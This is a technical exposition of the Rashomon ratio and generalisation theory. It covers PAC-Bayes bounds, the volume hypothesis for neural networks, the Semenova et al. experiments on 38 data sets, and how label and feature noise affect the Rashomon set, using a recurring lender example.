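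Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) found in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds in the literature, the best possible guarantee depends only on the distribution of empirical risks among models drawn from ρ. That distribution is the curve of anchored Rashomon ratios across all anchors. The shape of the model space and the source of the data affect the guarantee only through this curve, so a data set with random labels and one with real labels get the same guarantee if they have the same curve.

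A good guarantee therefore requires a large ratio. For MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, Picard-Weibel and colleagues calculated that one widely used bound can guarantee an error of at most 1.5% only if the reference distribution puts at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹² of its probability on models with a training error below 1.65%. They compare this with a model that has already sorted the digits into 20 perfect clusters and labels the clusters at random, which has a probability of only 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰ of getting a training error that low. So even a ratio of 10⁻¹² is a demanding requirement, and the bound does not imply that real problems meet it.

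In practice, researchers often get a large ratio by learning the reference distribution from part of the data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues object that most of the learning then happens before the bound applies. In 13 of the 14 published results they re-examined, testing the first-stage model on the remaining data gave a better guarantee than the PAC-Bayes bound. The ratio is large in such cases because training has already found good models.

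### Other measures of complexity

The VC dimension depends only on the hypothesis space. For the lender's thresholds it is 1 whether or not the scores separate good borrowers from bad ones, while the Rashomon ratio can vary widely between markets. With 10,000 loans, the VC bound on the gap was 0.039, and a Rashomon ratio of 0.22 gave a bound of 0.022. However, the VC bound covers every threshold, including the one the lender picks.

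For three other measures, Semenova and colleagues constructed pairs of data sets on which the measure and the ratio disagree.

Two data sets can have the same Rashomon ratio but very different algorithmic stability, which is the average change in a model's loss on a new example when one training example is deleted. In linear regression, for instance, the ratio depends only on the features, so changing the outcomes doesn't affect it. If every outcome is zero, deleting an example changes nothing. Suppose instead that the outcomes are zero except at one particular input, where they equal some number H half of the time. The fitted weights scale with H and the squared losses with H², so increasing H can make the instability arbitrarily large.

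This shows that the measures differ, but the difference is unfavourable to the ratio, because the second data set is harder to learn from and stability reflects that while the ratio does not. The PAC-Bayes bound cannot be used to support the ratio here, because it requires a bounded loss.

The geometric margin is the width of the widest empty strip that separates two classes. Semenova and colleagues consider lines through the origin that separate points in the unit square. With a tolerance of zero, the Rashomon ratio is the range of angles at which a line separates the classes, divided by 90 degrees. They correctly state that two data sets can have equal margins and ratios that differ by almost 1, but their example does not prove it, because the margins in their two data sets are equal only when a parameter a is 1/4, and the ratios are then 0.41 and 0.59.

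A different pair of data sets does prove it. In the first, one class is at (0, 0.1) and the other at (0.1, 0). Every line through the origin with a positive slope separates them, so the ratio is 1. In the second, the classes are at (0.9, 1) and (1, 0.9). The margin is still 0.14, but only lines close to the diagonal separate them, and the ratio drops to 0.07. Bringing the points closer together makes the difference between the ratios as close to 1 as one likes.

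Empirical local Rademacher complexity measures how well the models in the Rashomon set can match random labels. For example, if the models are thresholds on one feature between 0 and 1, the tolerance is zero and the two classes are perfectly separable, every threshold in the gap between the classes makes the same predictions on the training data. The set therefore has no capacity to fit random labels, and its complexity is zero. The Rashomon ratio is the width of the gap, which might be 0.1 in one data set and 0.9 in another. Local Rademacher complexity treats models with identical predictions as one model, as the pattern Rashomon ratio does, whereas the ordinary ratio increases with the number of copies.

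These results show only that the ratio differs from the other quantities. Experiments are needed to test whether it predicts the generalisation gap better than any of them.

### Flat minima and the learning coefficient

In deep learning, the closest concept to a large Rashomon set is a flat minimum, a setting of the weights around which the loss stays low in all directions. One definition of flatness, from Dinh and colleagues, is the volume of the connected region around a minimum in which the loss rises by at most ε. Semenova and colleagues point out that the Rashomon set is broader because it can include models from many separate minima, flat or not. It is also defined for decision trees and other discrete models, for which flatness has no meaning.

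PAC-Bayes theory explains why flatness might help. Q can be the distribution produced by adding random noise to the trained weights. Alquier explains that around a flat minimum, the training loss hardly changes even if the noise is large, and a wide Q is closer to a spread-out reference distribution. Dziugaite and Roy used this idea in 2017 to obtain the first informative bounds for deep networks. Their upper bounds on the MNIST error ranged from 0.16 to 0.22, while the actual error was about 0.03.

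A flatter minimum that is twice as wide along each of N weights occupies 2ᴺ times the volume, as *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) observes, so with 1,000 weights the factor is about 10³⁰¹. But many small regions can together have more volume than one large region, so the flatness of the minimum that training finds does not determine the ratio. Flatness also depends on how the weights are scaled. In a network with ReLU units, multiplying the weights into a hidden unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, but makes the loss 100 times as curved along the outgoing weights. The ratio for the whole space does not change, because the space already includes both settings.

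The learning coefficient λ, from the work of the statistician Sumio Watanabe, describes how the volume of near-optimal models shrinks as the tolerance t goes to zero. The true Rashomon ratio is then roughly proportional to t^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent is p/2 in the ridge regression formula with p features, and in other models with p parameters that each matter separately. Neural networks can have a much smaller exponent. Suppose a model predicts a·b·x and the best prediction is always zero, so the excess risk is proportional to a²b². If a and b are uniform between −1 and 1, the share of settings with a²b² ≤ 0.0001 is 5.6%, because either weight can be large if the other is small. For a model whose excess risk is proportional to a² + b², the share with a² + b² ≤ 0.0001 is 0.008%. The exponent is 1/2 for the first model and 1 for the second, although both have two weights.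 Under Watanabe's theory, the excess risk of Bayesian predictions, measured by log loss, is about λ/n for large n. Changing the reference distribution generally changes the ratio but not λ, as long as the new distribution gives some weight to the same near-optimal models. This is an advantage over the ratio, but λ describes only the limit of very small tolerances.

### Neural networks and the volume hypothesis

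For neural networks, the PAC-Bayes bound replaces the number of models with a ratio that may be far less extreme. One of Alquier's examples is a network with about a million weights, each either +1 or −1, and 10,000 training images. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰¹⁰⁰ such networks, so the union bound limits the gap to 5.9, which is meaningless because the gap cannot exceed 1. (Alquier prints 13.58, but the formula gives 5.9.) If a share of 10⁻⁴⁵⁰ of all weight settings fits the training images perfectly, the η = 0 form of the bound implies that these networks misclassify, on average, fewer than 10% of new images. If the labels were assigned by coin flips, the share would be about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ on average, which gives no guarantee.

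The volume hypothesis is that real problems are like the first case. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) defines it as the claim that, among weights with zero training error, those with low error on new data take up a large volume. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* adds the claim that the optimiser tends to land in regions in proportion to their volume. If both claims hold, networks generalise mainly because of their architecture, and gradient descent is just a fast way to find a typical member of the set. The rival view is that gradient descent is itself biased towards solutions that generalise.

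#### Why simple functions might take up more space

The guess-and-check procedure draws random weights until a network fits the data. If a single guess reproduces the true labelling rule with probability p, the procedure needs at most 1/p guesses on average. Berchenko (2024) and, separately, Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) used this to analyse how well the procedure generalises. Pakman and colleagues explain that it in effect chooses among about 1/p models, so a union bound over them contains ln(1/p). The PAC-Bayes bound contains the same logarithm.

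The probability p need not shrink as the network grows. Suppose that a network expresses the true rule whenever 300 of its binary weights have the right values, whatever the others are. Then p is at least 2⁻³⁰⁰ even if the network has a million weights, and ln(1/p) is at most 208. With 10,000 correctly labelled examples, networks that fit them all get at most about 2% of new cases wrong on average. Simple rules leave many weights free, so they take up more of the weight space. But the argument requires noise-free labels and a true rule that is simple for the architecture.

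Chiang and colleagues found that randomly drawn networks generalise as long as they fit the training data. *Neural Redshift* (2024) provides evidence that this is due to the architecture. It reproduced the result with a different loss function, but not with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. Pakman and colleagues go further, regarding the volume hypothesis as a consequence of the usual preference for simple functions. They argue that volume on its own explains little, because whether a network generalises depends on data outside the training set.

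#### Does gradient descent add anything?

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared trained networks with random ones by the functions they computed. They counted two networks as the same function if both gave the same label to every image in a test set. For each combination of architecture and data, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant, stopped each one when it first reached zero training error, and counted how often each function appeared. They then estimated how often the same function would appear among networks with random weights that fitted the training data.

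The two probabilities agreed closely for several types of network and for data that included handwritten digits, images of clothing and film reviews. The probabilities under random sampling varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training mostly found a small group of highly probable functions, which also had low error. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD is not the main source of the bias towards good functions, though they found that the optimiser and the batch size had smaller effects.

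Some features of the design favour agreement. The random-sampling probabilities come from an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. All the tasks had two classes, and the researchers discarded training runs that did not reach zero error. With a squared-error loss, they compared only functions that both methods had found. Pakman and colleagues consider the infinite-width assumption too strong for the conclusion to apply directly to practical networks.

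Guess-and-check avoids the approximation by drawing actual networks, but the two main studies reached different conclusions, which *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) summarises. Chiang and colleagues found that guess-and-check generalised about as well as gradient descent and improved with network width. Peleg and Hein, in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), found that it generalised worse, and that greater width helped only gradient descent, while greater depth hurt generalisation for both methods. They attributed the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues initialised the networks and normalised the loss.

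Peleg and Hein could only use tasks with two classes and at most 32 training examples, because the number of guesses needed rises steeply with the amount of data. Methods from physics allow larger training sets. Yang and colleagues (2026) used molecular dynamics simulations to estimate how much of the weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. In many of their models, the most common test performance among weights with low training loss was similar to or better than that of carefully tuned SGD. In one example, the advantage over SGD disappeared when the network was wide enough.

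Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict, so they tested sizes in between. They used networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 binary weights, and 30, 300 or 600 training images from ten classes. Drawing random weights was impractical at this scale, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which estimates the number of weight settings with each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and is less likely to accept a move to a combination that is common according to its current estimates. Each visit to a combination raises the estimate for it. Once the visits are spread evenly, the algorithm repeats the process with smaller adjustments. The longest run took 645 hours.

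The table shows the results for the smallest network on MNIST. The random figure is the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit all the training images.

| Training images | Random | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

Across three architectures and two data sets, the advantage of gradient training shrank in all 12 comparisons as the training set grew from 30 to 300 images. Pakman and colleagues concluded that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. The accuracies of the fitting networks also clustered more tightly around the most common value, so a typical network's accuracy better predicted the others'.

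The evidence for this reconciliation is weaker beyond 300 images. In four of the 12 comparisons, gradient descent's advantage in percentage points grew again between 300 and 600 images, though most of these increases were small next to the variation between training runs. Its relative advantage also grew with more data. In the table, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. Gradient descent did better in every comparison, and its advantage with 600 images was still between 5 and 14 percentage points. The claim that this advantage vanishes with much more data rests on the results of Yang and colleagues, who used a different method and different networks.

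*Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) gives an upper bound on the number of examples needed for randomly chosen networks that fit the data to generalise. The researchers tested the bound on deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, with labels generated by another such network. For each setting, they drew 1,000 networks with a training loss below 0.01, and the test losses were consistent with the bound. They avoided SGD because it might favour some of the networks that fit the data over others. The result supports the first half of the volume hypothesis in a simple setting, but it does not show whether training behaves like random sampling. *Deep lifts* (2026), whose subtitle states that neural networks can generalise "even with the dumbest optimizer", takes the same side of the debate.

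In the measurements with up to 600 images, gradient descent improves generalisation in a way the Rashomon ratio does not capture. The PAC-Bayes bound applies to the typical network that fits the data. If training reliably reaches a part of the set where networks generalise unusually well, the bound for that part is looser, because it makes up a smaller share of the hypothesis space. The ratio can therefore understate how well a trained network generalises, by an amount that depends on the optimiser.

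## What experiments show about the ratio and generalisation

For ratios as small as 10⁻³⁹, the PAC-Bayes bound guarantees a small generalisation gap only with many thousands of examples. But models often generalise much better than their bounds guarantee, so a large ratio could still go with good generalisation in practice. Semenova and colleagues tested this on 38 classification problems from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of data sets for comparing algorithms.

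### The study of 38 data sets

The smallest data set had 100 examples and the largest had 245,057. The experiment had three steps for each:

1. Train five standard algorithms: logistic regression, which combines the features in one weighted sum; CART, which builds a single decision tree; random forests and boosted trees, which combine many trees; and support vector machines with a flexible kernel.
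2. Estimate the Rashomon ratio among decision trees of depth seven by importance sampling, with a tolerance of 0.05.
3. Compare the ratio with the spread between the five algorithms' accuracies and with the gap between training and test accuracy.

Logistic regression and CART represent the theorems' simple models, and the other three algorithms represent the complex ones. If the theorems apply to real problems, the simple algorithms should perform as well as the complex ones when the Rashomon ratio is large.

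The hypothesis space of interest contains every model the five algorithms can produce. Nobody can sample from that space, so decision trees stand in for it. Semenova and colleagues justify this choice by noting that deep enough trees can approximate many other kinds of model. They add that this worked for their tabular data but may not work for images.

The measurable ratios range from 1.2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, when one of 250,000 sampled trees is good, to 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹, when all of them are. The paper prints these as percentages, so 10⁻³⁹ appears as 10⁻³⁷%. Dividing each published ratio by the maximum gives the share of sampled trees that were good.

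| Order of magnitude of the ratio | Share of sampled trees that were good | Number of data sets | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³⁹ or 10⁻⁴⁰ ("large") | 3.4% to 100% | 15 | Credit Card, Voting, MNIST 0 versus 1 |
| 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.6% to 3.1% | 7 | Iris, Wine, Mushroom |
| 10⁻⁴² or 10⁻⁴³ ("small") | 0.03% to 0.3% | 3 | Banknote, Monks-1 |
| Too small to measure | Below 1 in 250,000 | 13 | MNIST 4 versus 9, Monks-2, Eye State |

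Semenova and colleagues found that, on every data set with a large ratio, the training accuracies of the five algorithms were within about 5 percentage points of one another. Each algorithm's test accuracy on these data sets was also within about 5 points of its training accuracy.

Results varied across the data sets with small Rashomon ratios. On Banknote and MNIST 4 versus 9 (telling apart two handwritten digits), all five algorithms were accurate and generalised well. On Monks-2 and Eye State, the algorithms performed very differently, and the models generalised on only one of the two data sets.

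A large ratio therefore went with good generalisation every time, but a small ratio did not predict poor generalisation. Only 15 of the 38 data sets had large ratios, so the evidence for the first finding is weaker than the total suggests. Even if the data sets were a random sample of real problems, 15 successes out of 15 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%, at 95% confidence.

Some pairs of data sets differ little except in the task, which makes them useful controls. MNIST 0 versus 1 and MNIST 4 versus 9 have the same 784 features and about 13,000 examples each. The ratio for 0 versus 1 is at least 9,000 times the ratio for 4 versus 9, but the algorithms generalised well on both. In this pair the ratio reflects how easily random splits separate the digits and did not predict the generalisation gap.

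### How much of the pattern comes from the measurement

The agreement between algorithms is partly a result of the method. A large ratio means that at least 3.4% of trees with random splits come within 5 points of the best training accuracy among the five algorithms. CART, random forests and boosted trees choose their splits to fit the data, so they should nearly always come within 5 points too. Only logistic regression and support vector machines, which are not trees, could easily have given different results.

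A second effect is that the ratio can be large when outcomes are hard to predict. The sampling method labels each leaf from the training data, so a sampled tree fits those data at least as well as a rule that always predicts the more common outcome. Suppose that 80% of the lender's borrowers repaid and the best algorithm classifies 84% of borrowers correctly. Every sampled tree then classifies at least 80% correctly, which is within the tolerance, so the ratio is at its maximum. The algorithms all score between roughly 80% and 84%, and they score about the same on new loans because the share of defaulters hardly changes. The lender would see a large ratio, similar algorithms and good generalisation even though the models had learned almost nothing.

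Credit Card, Student and Survival all have the maximum ratio. Semenova and colleagues repeated the experiment without regularising the algorithms, and the second run suggests that the maximum ratio is the reason. Results for some of the data sets are below.

| Data set | Good trees, regularised algorithms | Good trees, unregularised algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Credit Card, Student, Survival | 100% | Below 1 in 250,000 |
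| SPECT | 64% | 0.03% |
| Voting | 75% | 35% |
| Skin Segmentation | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Seeds | 6.2% | 8.9% |

The number of data sets with large ratios fell from 15 to six between the two runs, although the data and the method of drawing trees stayed the same. The main difference is the benchmark, because a tree counts as good only if it performs nearly as well as the best of the five algorithms. Without regularisation, a random forest can memorise noise in the training data and set a benchmark that no random tree can come close to. The ratio did not change on Skin Segmentation, where there is presumably little noise to memorise.

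The second run partly supports the ratio. Even without regularisation to limit overfitting, Semenova and colleagues again found that the algorithms had similar scores and generalised well where the ratio was large. A ratio measured against unregularised algorithms falls when they fit the training data far better than random trees do. This is often a sign of overfitting, but it can also mean that the data contain a complicated pattern only a flexible algorithm can find, and the ratio does not distinguish the two.

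The cutoff between large and small ratios could also have been set differently. Semenova and colleagues chose it based on the range their importance weights allow, and they warn that results might differ for other data sets and other ways of measuring the set. Under this cutoff, Skin Segmentation has a large ratio, with 3.4% good trees, while Monks-3, with 3.1%, does not.

### Sample size and the quality of features

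Semenova and colleagues name the amount of data and the quality of the features as other causes of good generalisation. More data shrink the generalisation gap whatever the ratio is. However, the median number of examples is 400 for the 15 data sets with large ratios and about 1,050 for the 16 with small or unmeasurable ones, so sample size does not seem to explain the whole result.

Sample size can distort the ratio, however. A tree of depth seven has 128 leaves, and some of the data sets have fewer than 200 examples, so many leaves contain a single example. A leaf labelled from the data always classifies its only example correctly. Random trees can therefore fit a small data set well by memorising it, which raises the ratio regardless of how predictable the outcome is.

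Features affect the ratio more directly. Semenova and colleagues ranked the 30 features of a breast cancer data set by their statistical association with the diagnosis and removed them one at a time, starting with the weakest. The ratio rose until about six features were left, then fell as the models began to lose accuracy. The prediction problem stayed the same, so the choice of features alone changed the ratio. Semenova and colleagues suggest that irrelevant features may explain cases where the algorithms agree but the ratio is small.

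The paper is inconsistent about correlated features. One appendix states that highly correlated features make the ratio artificially small, but in the next appendix's experiment, copies of useful features made it larger. Both could be true if correlated features shrink the ratio when they are useless and enlarge it when they are useful, but the paper does not draw this distinction.

### The distance from the theorems

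The measured ratios are much too small for Theorem 6 to explain the results. With 100,000 simple models, the theorem requires a ratio of 0.0053%, and the largest ratio in the study is smaller by a factor of about 10³⁴.

The share of good trees in the sample is far higher, and even 3.4% is above the 0.0053% threshold. But the theorem requires the simple models to be drawn before anyone sees the data, and these trees have leaves labelled from the training data.

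The PAC-Bayes bound does not explain the results either. With a ratio of 10⁻³⁹, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 at 95% confidence takes about 20,000 examples. Of the 15 data sets with large ratios, only Credit Card and Skin Segmentation have that many. Even where the bound applies, it varies little across the measured ratios. For a data set with 1,000 examples, moving from the largest to the smallest measurable ratio, a factor of 250,000, raises the guaranteed gap by only about 6%.

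So the small gaps on the other 13 data sets must have another cause, such as regularisation or a pattern simple enough for each algorithm to find. Semenova and colleagues accurately describe their results as consistent with their theory, but the experiment would probably have produced the same results even if the theorems were irrelevant.

### Similar scores as a sign of a large ratio

Estimating a ratio takes hundreds of thousands of sampled trees, so Semenova and colleagues propose a check that needs less computation. An analyst runs several standard algorithms, as most analysts already do. If the algorithms perform similarly and their models generalise, the Rashomon set may be large, and a slow search for a simpler model is more likely to succeed.

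The study shows that large ratios go with similar scores across algorithms, but the proposed check works in reverse, inferring a large ratio from similar scores. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge two counterexamples, Banknote and MNIST 4 versus 9, where scores were similar but the ratio was not large. They describe test accuracy as similar across algorithms on the 20 data sets with the highest ratios, so with these two, at least 22 data sets had similar scores. Only 15 of those had large ratios, so the check was right at most 68% of the time. That is better than the 39% of all data sets that had large ratios, but similar scores are still only a hint of a large ratio.

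The five algorithms could also score alike without a large Rashomon set, if they all found practically the same model. Semenova, Rudin and Parr discuss this problem in the 2019 preprint and offer two ways around it.

One way to tell whether a Rashomon set is large is to measure how often the models' predictions differ on the same examples. If the models disagree often but score equally well, they are different members of the set. If we also assume that the set is convex and that models with different predictions are far apart, the set contains every model between them, so it must be fairly large.

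The other is a growth argument. Suppose a simple model and a complex one are both in the set, and that each step up in complexity brings in at least C times as many good models as the step before. With T levels of complexity, the set contains at least

(Cᵀ − 1)/(C − 1)

models. For C = 10 and seven levels, that is 1,111,111. But the argument gives only a lower bound on the number of good models, and the hypothesis space may grow much faster. Among the more than 10¹⁸⁷ full trees of depth seven with 20 yes-or-no features, 1.1 million good ones would be a negligible share. Semenova, Rudin and Parr concede that the argument leaves out the size of the set relative to the hypothesis space.

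If logistic regression or CART scores as well as a random forest, the analyst already has an accurate, fairly simple model. The check is useful mainly to someone who wants an even simpler one, such as a scoring system with a few whole-number weights.

### The Rashomon curve and its elbow

In the preprint, Semenova, Rudin and Parr also use the ratio to choose how complex a model should be. They start with a series of hypothesis spaces, each containing the one before it. For the 38 classification data sets, the series consists of decision trees of depth one to seven. For 14 further data sets with numerical outcomes, it consists of polynomials of degree one to eight in three features, fitted by ridge regression.

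Each space on the ladder gives one point on a graph, with the lowest training error in the space on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of the Rashomon ratio, or of the set's volume in the regression cases, on the vertical axis. Joining the points gives the Rashomon curve. Typically, the first few steps up the ladder reduce the training error while the ratio stays roughly level. Later steps barely reduce the error, but the ratio falls sharply. The curve looks like the Greek letter Γ, and its corner is called the Rashomon elbow.

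Semenova, Rudin and Parr propose using the elbow, which they define as the space with the highest ratio among those whose lowest training error is about equal to that of the richest space. They also suggest a geometric version, which picks the point farthest from the straight line between the two ends of the curve. A third version doesn't use the ratio. It starts with the richest space, moves to simpler spaces one at a time, and stops just before the training error jumps.

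Suppose the lender's trees have the lowest training errors shown below. The last column gives the highest ratio the sampling method can return at each depth, which is one half raised to the power of the number of leaves.

| Depth | Lowest training error | Highest possible estimate of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.270 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.210 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
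| 5 | 0.205 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 6 | 0.200 | 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 7 | 0.200 | 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹ |

The elbow is at depth four if "about equal" means within 0.01, and at depth five if it means within 0.005. The analyst has to choose the tolerance, and the preprint leaves the balance between accuracy and ratio to the practitioner.

#### How well the elbow chose

Semenova, Rudin and Parr report that all 52 data sets followed the pattern in whole or in part. On Skin Segmentation, for example, the elbow was at depth three. They sort the classification results into three kinds. On data sets like Column 2C, where trees overfitted from depth four, the elbow avoided the overfitting. On others, every depth generalised about equally well, so the elbow gave a simpler tree that performed about as well as the deeper ones. On the rest, no depth generalised, and the elbow was no worse than the alternatives. They conclude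 that the elbow either helps or makes no difference. Unlike the usual methods, it needs only training data, so the analyst does not have to set examples aside.

The 52 successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because almost any curve would count as one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr count curves with only the horizontal part, which they attribute to problems too hard for every space on the ladder, and curves with only the vertical part, which they attribute to easy problems. Credit Card has only the vertical part, but its ratio in the 38-data-set study suggests instead that the data contain little that any tree can learn, so one split does as well as many.

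For trees, the collapse of the ratio is also a result of the sampling method. At depth six, one good tree in 250,000 gives an estimate of about 2 × 10⁻²⁵. At depth seven, the highest possible estimate is 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹. The estimated ratio must therefore fall between these depths on every data set, even one with random labels. The flat part has a similar cause. From depth one to three, the highest possible estimate drops by less than two orders of magnitude, which is hardly visible on an axis that covers nearly 40.

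In the regression cases, the number of terms rises from four at degree one to 165 at degree eight. The formula for the Rashomon set's volume includes the volume of a unit ball with one dimension per term, which is 4.9 for four terms and less than 10⁻⁸² for 165. The data affect the other factors in the formula, but this one shrinks as the degree rises for every data set.

If the ratio always falls as trees get deeper, the accurate hypothesis space with the highest ratio is the shallowest accurate one. The elbow rule for trees then amounts to choosing the smallest depth that fits the training data about as well as the largest. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it does not need the ratio, which is why the version without a ratio works.

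The rule can also fail, because training error alone does not reveal overfitting. Suppose one cut-off on income captures everything predictable about the lender's 200 past loans and the rest is chance. Deeper trees can keep fitting the chance part, so the lowest training error keeps falling as depth increases and the rule picks a deep tree, even though a tree with one split would do better on new loans. The preprint's random trees probably memorise noise more slowly than trees built to fit the data, which may have helped the elbow on data sets like Column 2C.

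The version published in 2022 omits the curve, the elbow and the discussion of whether the algorithms find different models. It keeps the 38 data sets, the five algorithms and the advice to look for a simpler model when the algorithms agree. It adds an analysis of noise, which Semenova, Chen and colleagues extended in 2023 with experiments on 19 data sets.

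## Why noisy data enlarge the Rashomon set

In the 2022 study, large Rashomon ratios occurred on both easy problems, such as Voting, and hard ones, such as Credit Card. Semenova and colleagues looked for a cause of large ratios that an analyst could recognise before training any model, and proposed noise. If outcomes are partly random, many models should do about equally well. This often holds, but how much the Rashomon set grows depends on the kind of noise, and in one published result the set shrinks while the Rashomon ratio rises.

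### Flipped labels

Suppose that a clerk records the wrong outcome for each loan with probability ρ, which is less than one half. A model that misjudges a loan still disagrees with the record unless the clerk made a mistake, and a model that judges it correctly disagrees with the record only if the clerk did. If the model's true risk on the real outcomes is L, its true risk on the recorded ones is

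(1 − ρ)L + ρ(1 − L) = (1 − 2ρ)L + ρ.

The final ρ is the same for every model, so it cancels when we compare two of them, and the noise multiplies every excess risk by 1 − 2ρ. A model is within γ of the best on the noisy labels exactly when it is within γ/(1 − 2ρ) of the best on the clean labels. Flipping labels therefore has the same effect on the true Rashomon set as widening the tolerance.

With ρ = 0.2, a tolerance of 0.05 acts like one of 0.083. For the lender's two normal classes, the good thresholds then run from −0.89 to 0.89 instead of from −0.67 to 0.67, and the Rashomon ratio for thresholds between −3 and 3 rises from 0.22 to about 0.30. In their 2023 paper, Semenova and colleagues cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of labels in real data sets are wrong. If the errors were uniform, a tolerance of 0.05 would act like one of 0.06 with 8% of labels wrong and 0.22 with 38.5%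 wrong.

Theorem 8 in the 2022 paper is a weaker result, that the true Rashomon set does not shrink under such noise. Semenova and colleagues add that the set may not change at all, because the error rates of all its models rise by the same amount. This explanation is slightly off, because a model's error rate rises by ρ(1 − 2L), which is larger for better models. In the example, the error rate rises by 13.7 percentage points for the best threshold and by 11.7 for the threshold at 0.67.

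The set stays the same only if no model has an excess risk between γ and γ/(1 − 2ρ). For example, if the lender has one good rule and 999 rules that are 0.18 worse, no new rule enters the set at a tolerance of 0.01 until the clerk gets more than 47% of the outcomes wrong.

Noise adds models to the set without improving them. A threshold of 0.89 still makes 8.3 more mistakes per hundred than the best threshold on the noise-free outcomes. If the randomness is in the borrowers' lives, such as an unexpected job loss, the noisy outcomes are the real ones, and the 0.89 threshold makes only 5 more mistakes per hundred. If the randomness comes from the clerk, the real gap is still 8.3, and the noise only makes it harder to detect.

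A larger ratio of this kind also does little to improve generalisation, because the PAC-Bayes bound on the generalisation gap depends on the ratio only through its logarithm. Meanwhile, the error rate of the best threshold rises from 15.9% to 29.5%.

The result also depends on how the set and the hypothesis space are defined. With an anchor of 0.20, the anchored set contains the thresholds from −0.60 to 0.60 on the real outcomes but none on the noisy ones, because even the best threshold is then wrong more than 20% of the time. If the hypothesis space can produce every possible labelling, the pattern ratio does not depend on the labels, so noise does not change it.

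If some labels are noisier than others, the true Rashomon set can even shrink. Suppose the self-employed and the retired each make up 10% of applicants. One rule misjudges all the self-employed, another misjudges all the retired, and neither makes any other mistakes, so both have a risk of 0.10. If the clerk records the wrong outcome for 40% of the self-employed and makes no other errors, the first rule disagrees with 6% of the records and the second with 14%. At a tolerance of 0.05, the second rule is no longer in the set.

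### Two overlapping classes

Noise can also affect the features. In the lender's market, less reliable scores would bring the two classes closer together relative to their spread. Let the means be −m and m and the standard deviation 1. The excess risk of a threshold t is then

Φ(m) − ½Φ(m − t) − ½Φ(m + t).

The table shows how the Rashomon ratio at a tolerance of 0.05 depends on the distance between the means, 2m. Its last two columns use two of the reference distributions from the earlier example.

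| Distance between the means | Error rate of the best threshold | Ratio, thresholds from −3 to 3 | Ratio, thresholds on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 45% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 35% | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.1% | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 10 | below 0.001% | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The Rashomon ratio is high when the classes nearly coincide, because every threshold is then about as bad as guessing. It is also high when they are far apart, because almost any threshold between them is nearly perfect. The ratio is the same for classes 0.75 apart and classes 4 apart, although the best threshold misjudges 35% of applicants at the smaller distance and 2% at the larger. A large ratio can therefore mean that a problem is easy or that it is hopeless, so the analyst needs the error rate to tell which.

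Semenova and colleagues stated part of this as Conjecture 9, which they checked numerically because the equations have no closed-form solution. The third part of the conjecture is that the good thresholds span the smallest range when the means are about two standard deviations apart, whatever the tolerance.

A short calculation explains why the distance is about two for small tolerances. Near the best threshold, the excess risk is approximately ½·m·φ(m)·t², where φ is the normal density. The factor m·φ(m) measures how sharply the risk rises around the best threshold, and it is largest at m = 1, which corresponds to a distance of two. The distance increases with the tolerance, to 2.07 at a tolerance of 0.05 and about 2.4 at 0.2.

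The second part of the conjecture concerns scores whose means stay fixed while the noise grows. Once the standard deviation exceeds the distance between the means divided by 2√2, more noise widens the range of good thresholds. Below that level, more noise can narrow the range, so adding a little noise to a clean problem can shrink the Rashomon set. For example, if the means are 6 points apart and the tolerance is 0.05, the good thresholds span 3.5 points when the standard deviation is 1, 2.8 points when it is 1.5, and 4.0 points when it is 3.

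Coupkova and Boutin proved the general shape of the curve relating the Rashomon ratio to the distance between two equally common normal classes, for linear classifiers with one feature (Lemma 4) or any number (Lemma 5). The ratio is 1 when the classes coincide, approaches 1 as they move apart, and has a minimum above zero in between. The limit of 1 for distant classes assumes that every classifier assigns the correct label to each side of its boundary. If half of the classifiers had their labels reversed, the ratio would approach one half.

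Their estimates of about 0.36 with one feature and 0.18 with two, both at a distance of two, are roughly the lowest points of these curves. With ten features, the lowest estimates were 0.001 and 0, too small to show where the minimum lies.

The ratio falls with more features because random classifiers become less likely to point along the line through the two means. In ten dimensions, most random directions are nearly perpendicular to that line, and half of them retain less than about 23% of the distance between the classes. The ratio therefore cannot reach one half until the classes are about 14 standard deviations apart, even though the best linear classifier errs on only 0.1% of cases at a distance of six standard deviations.

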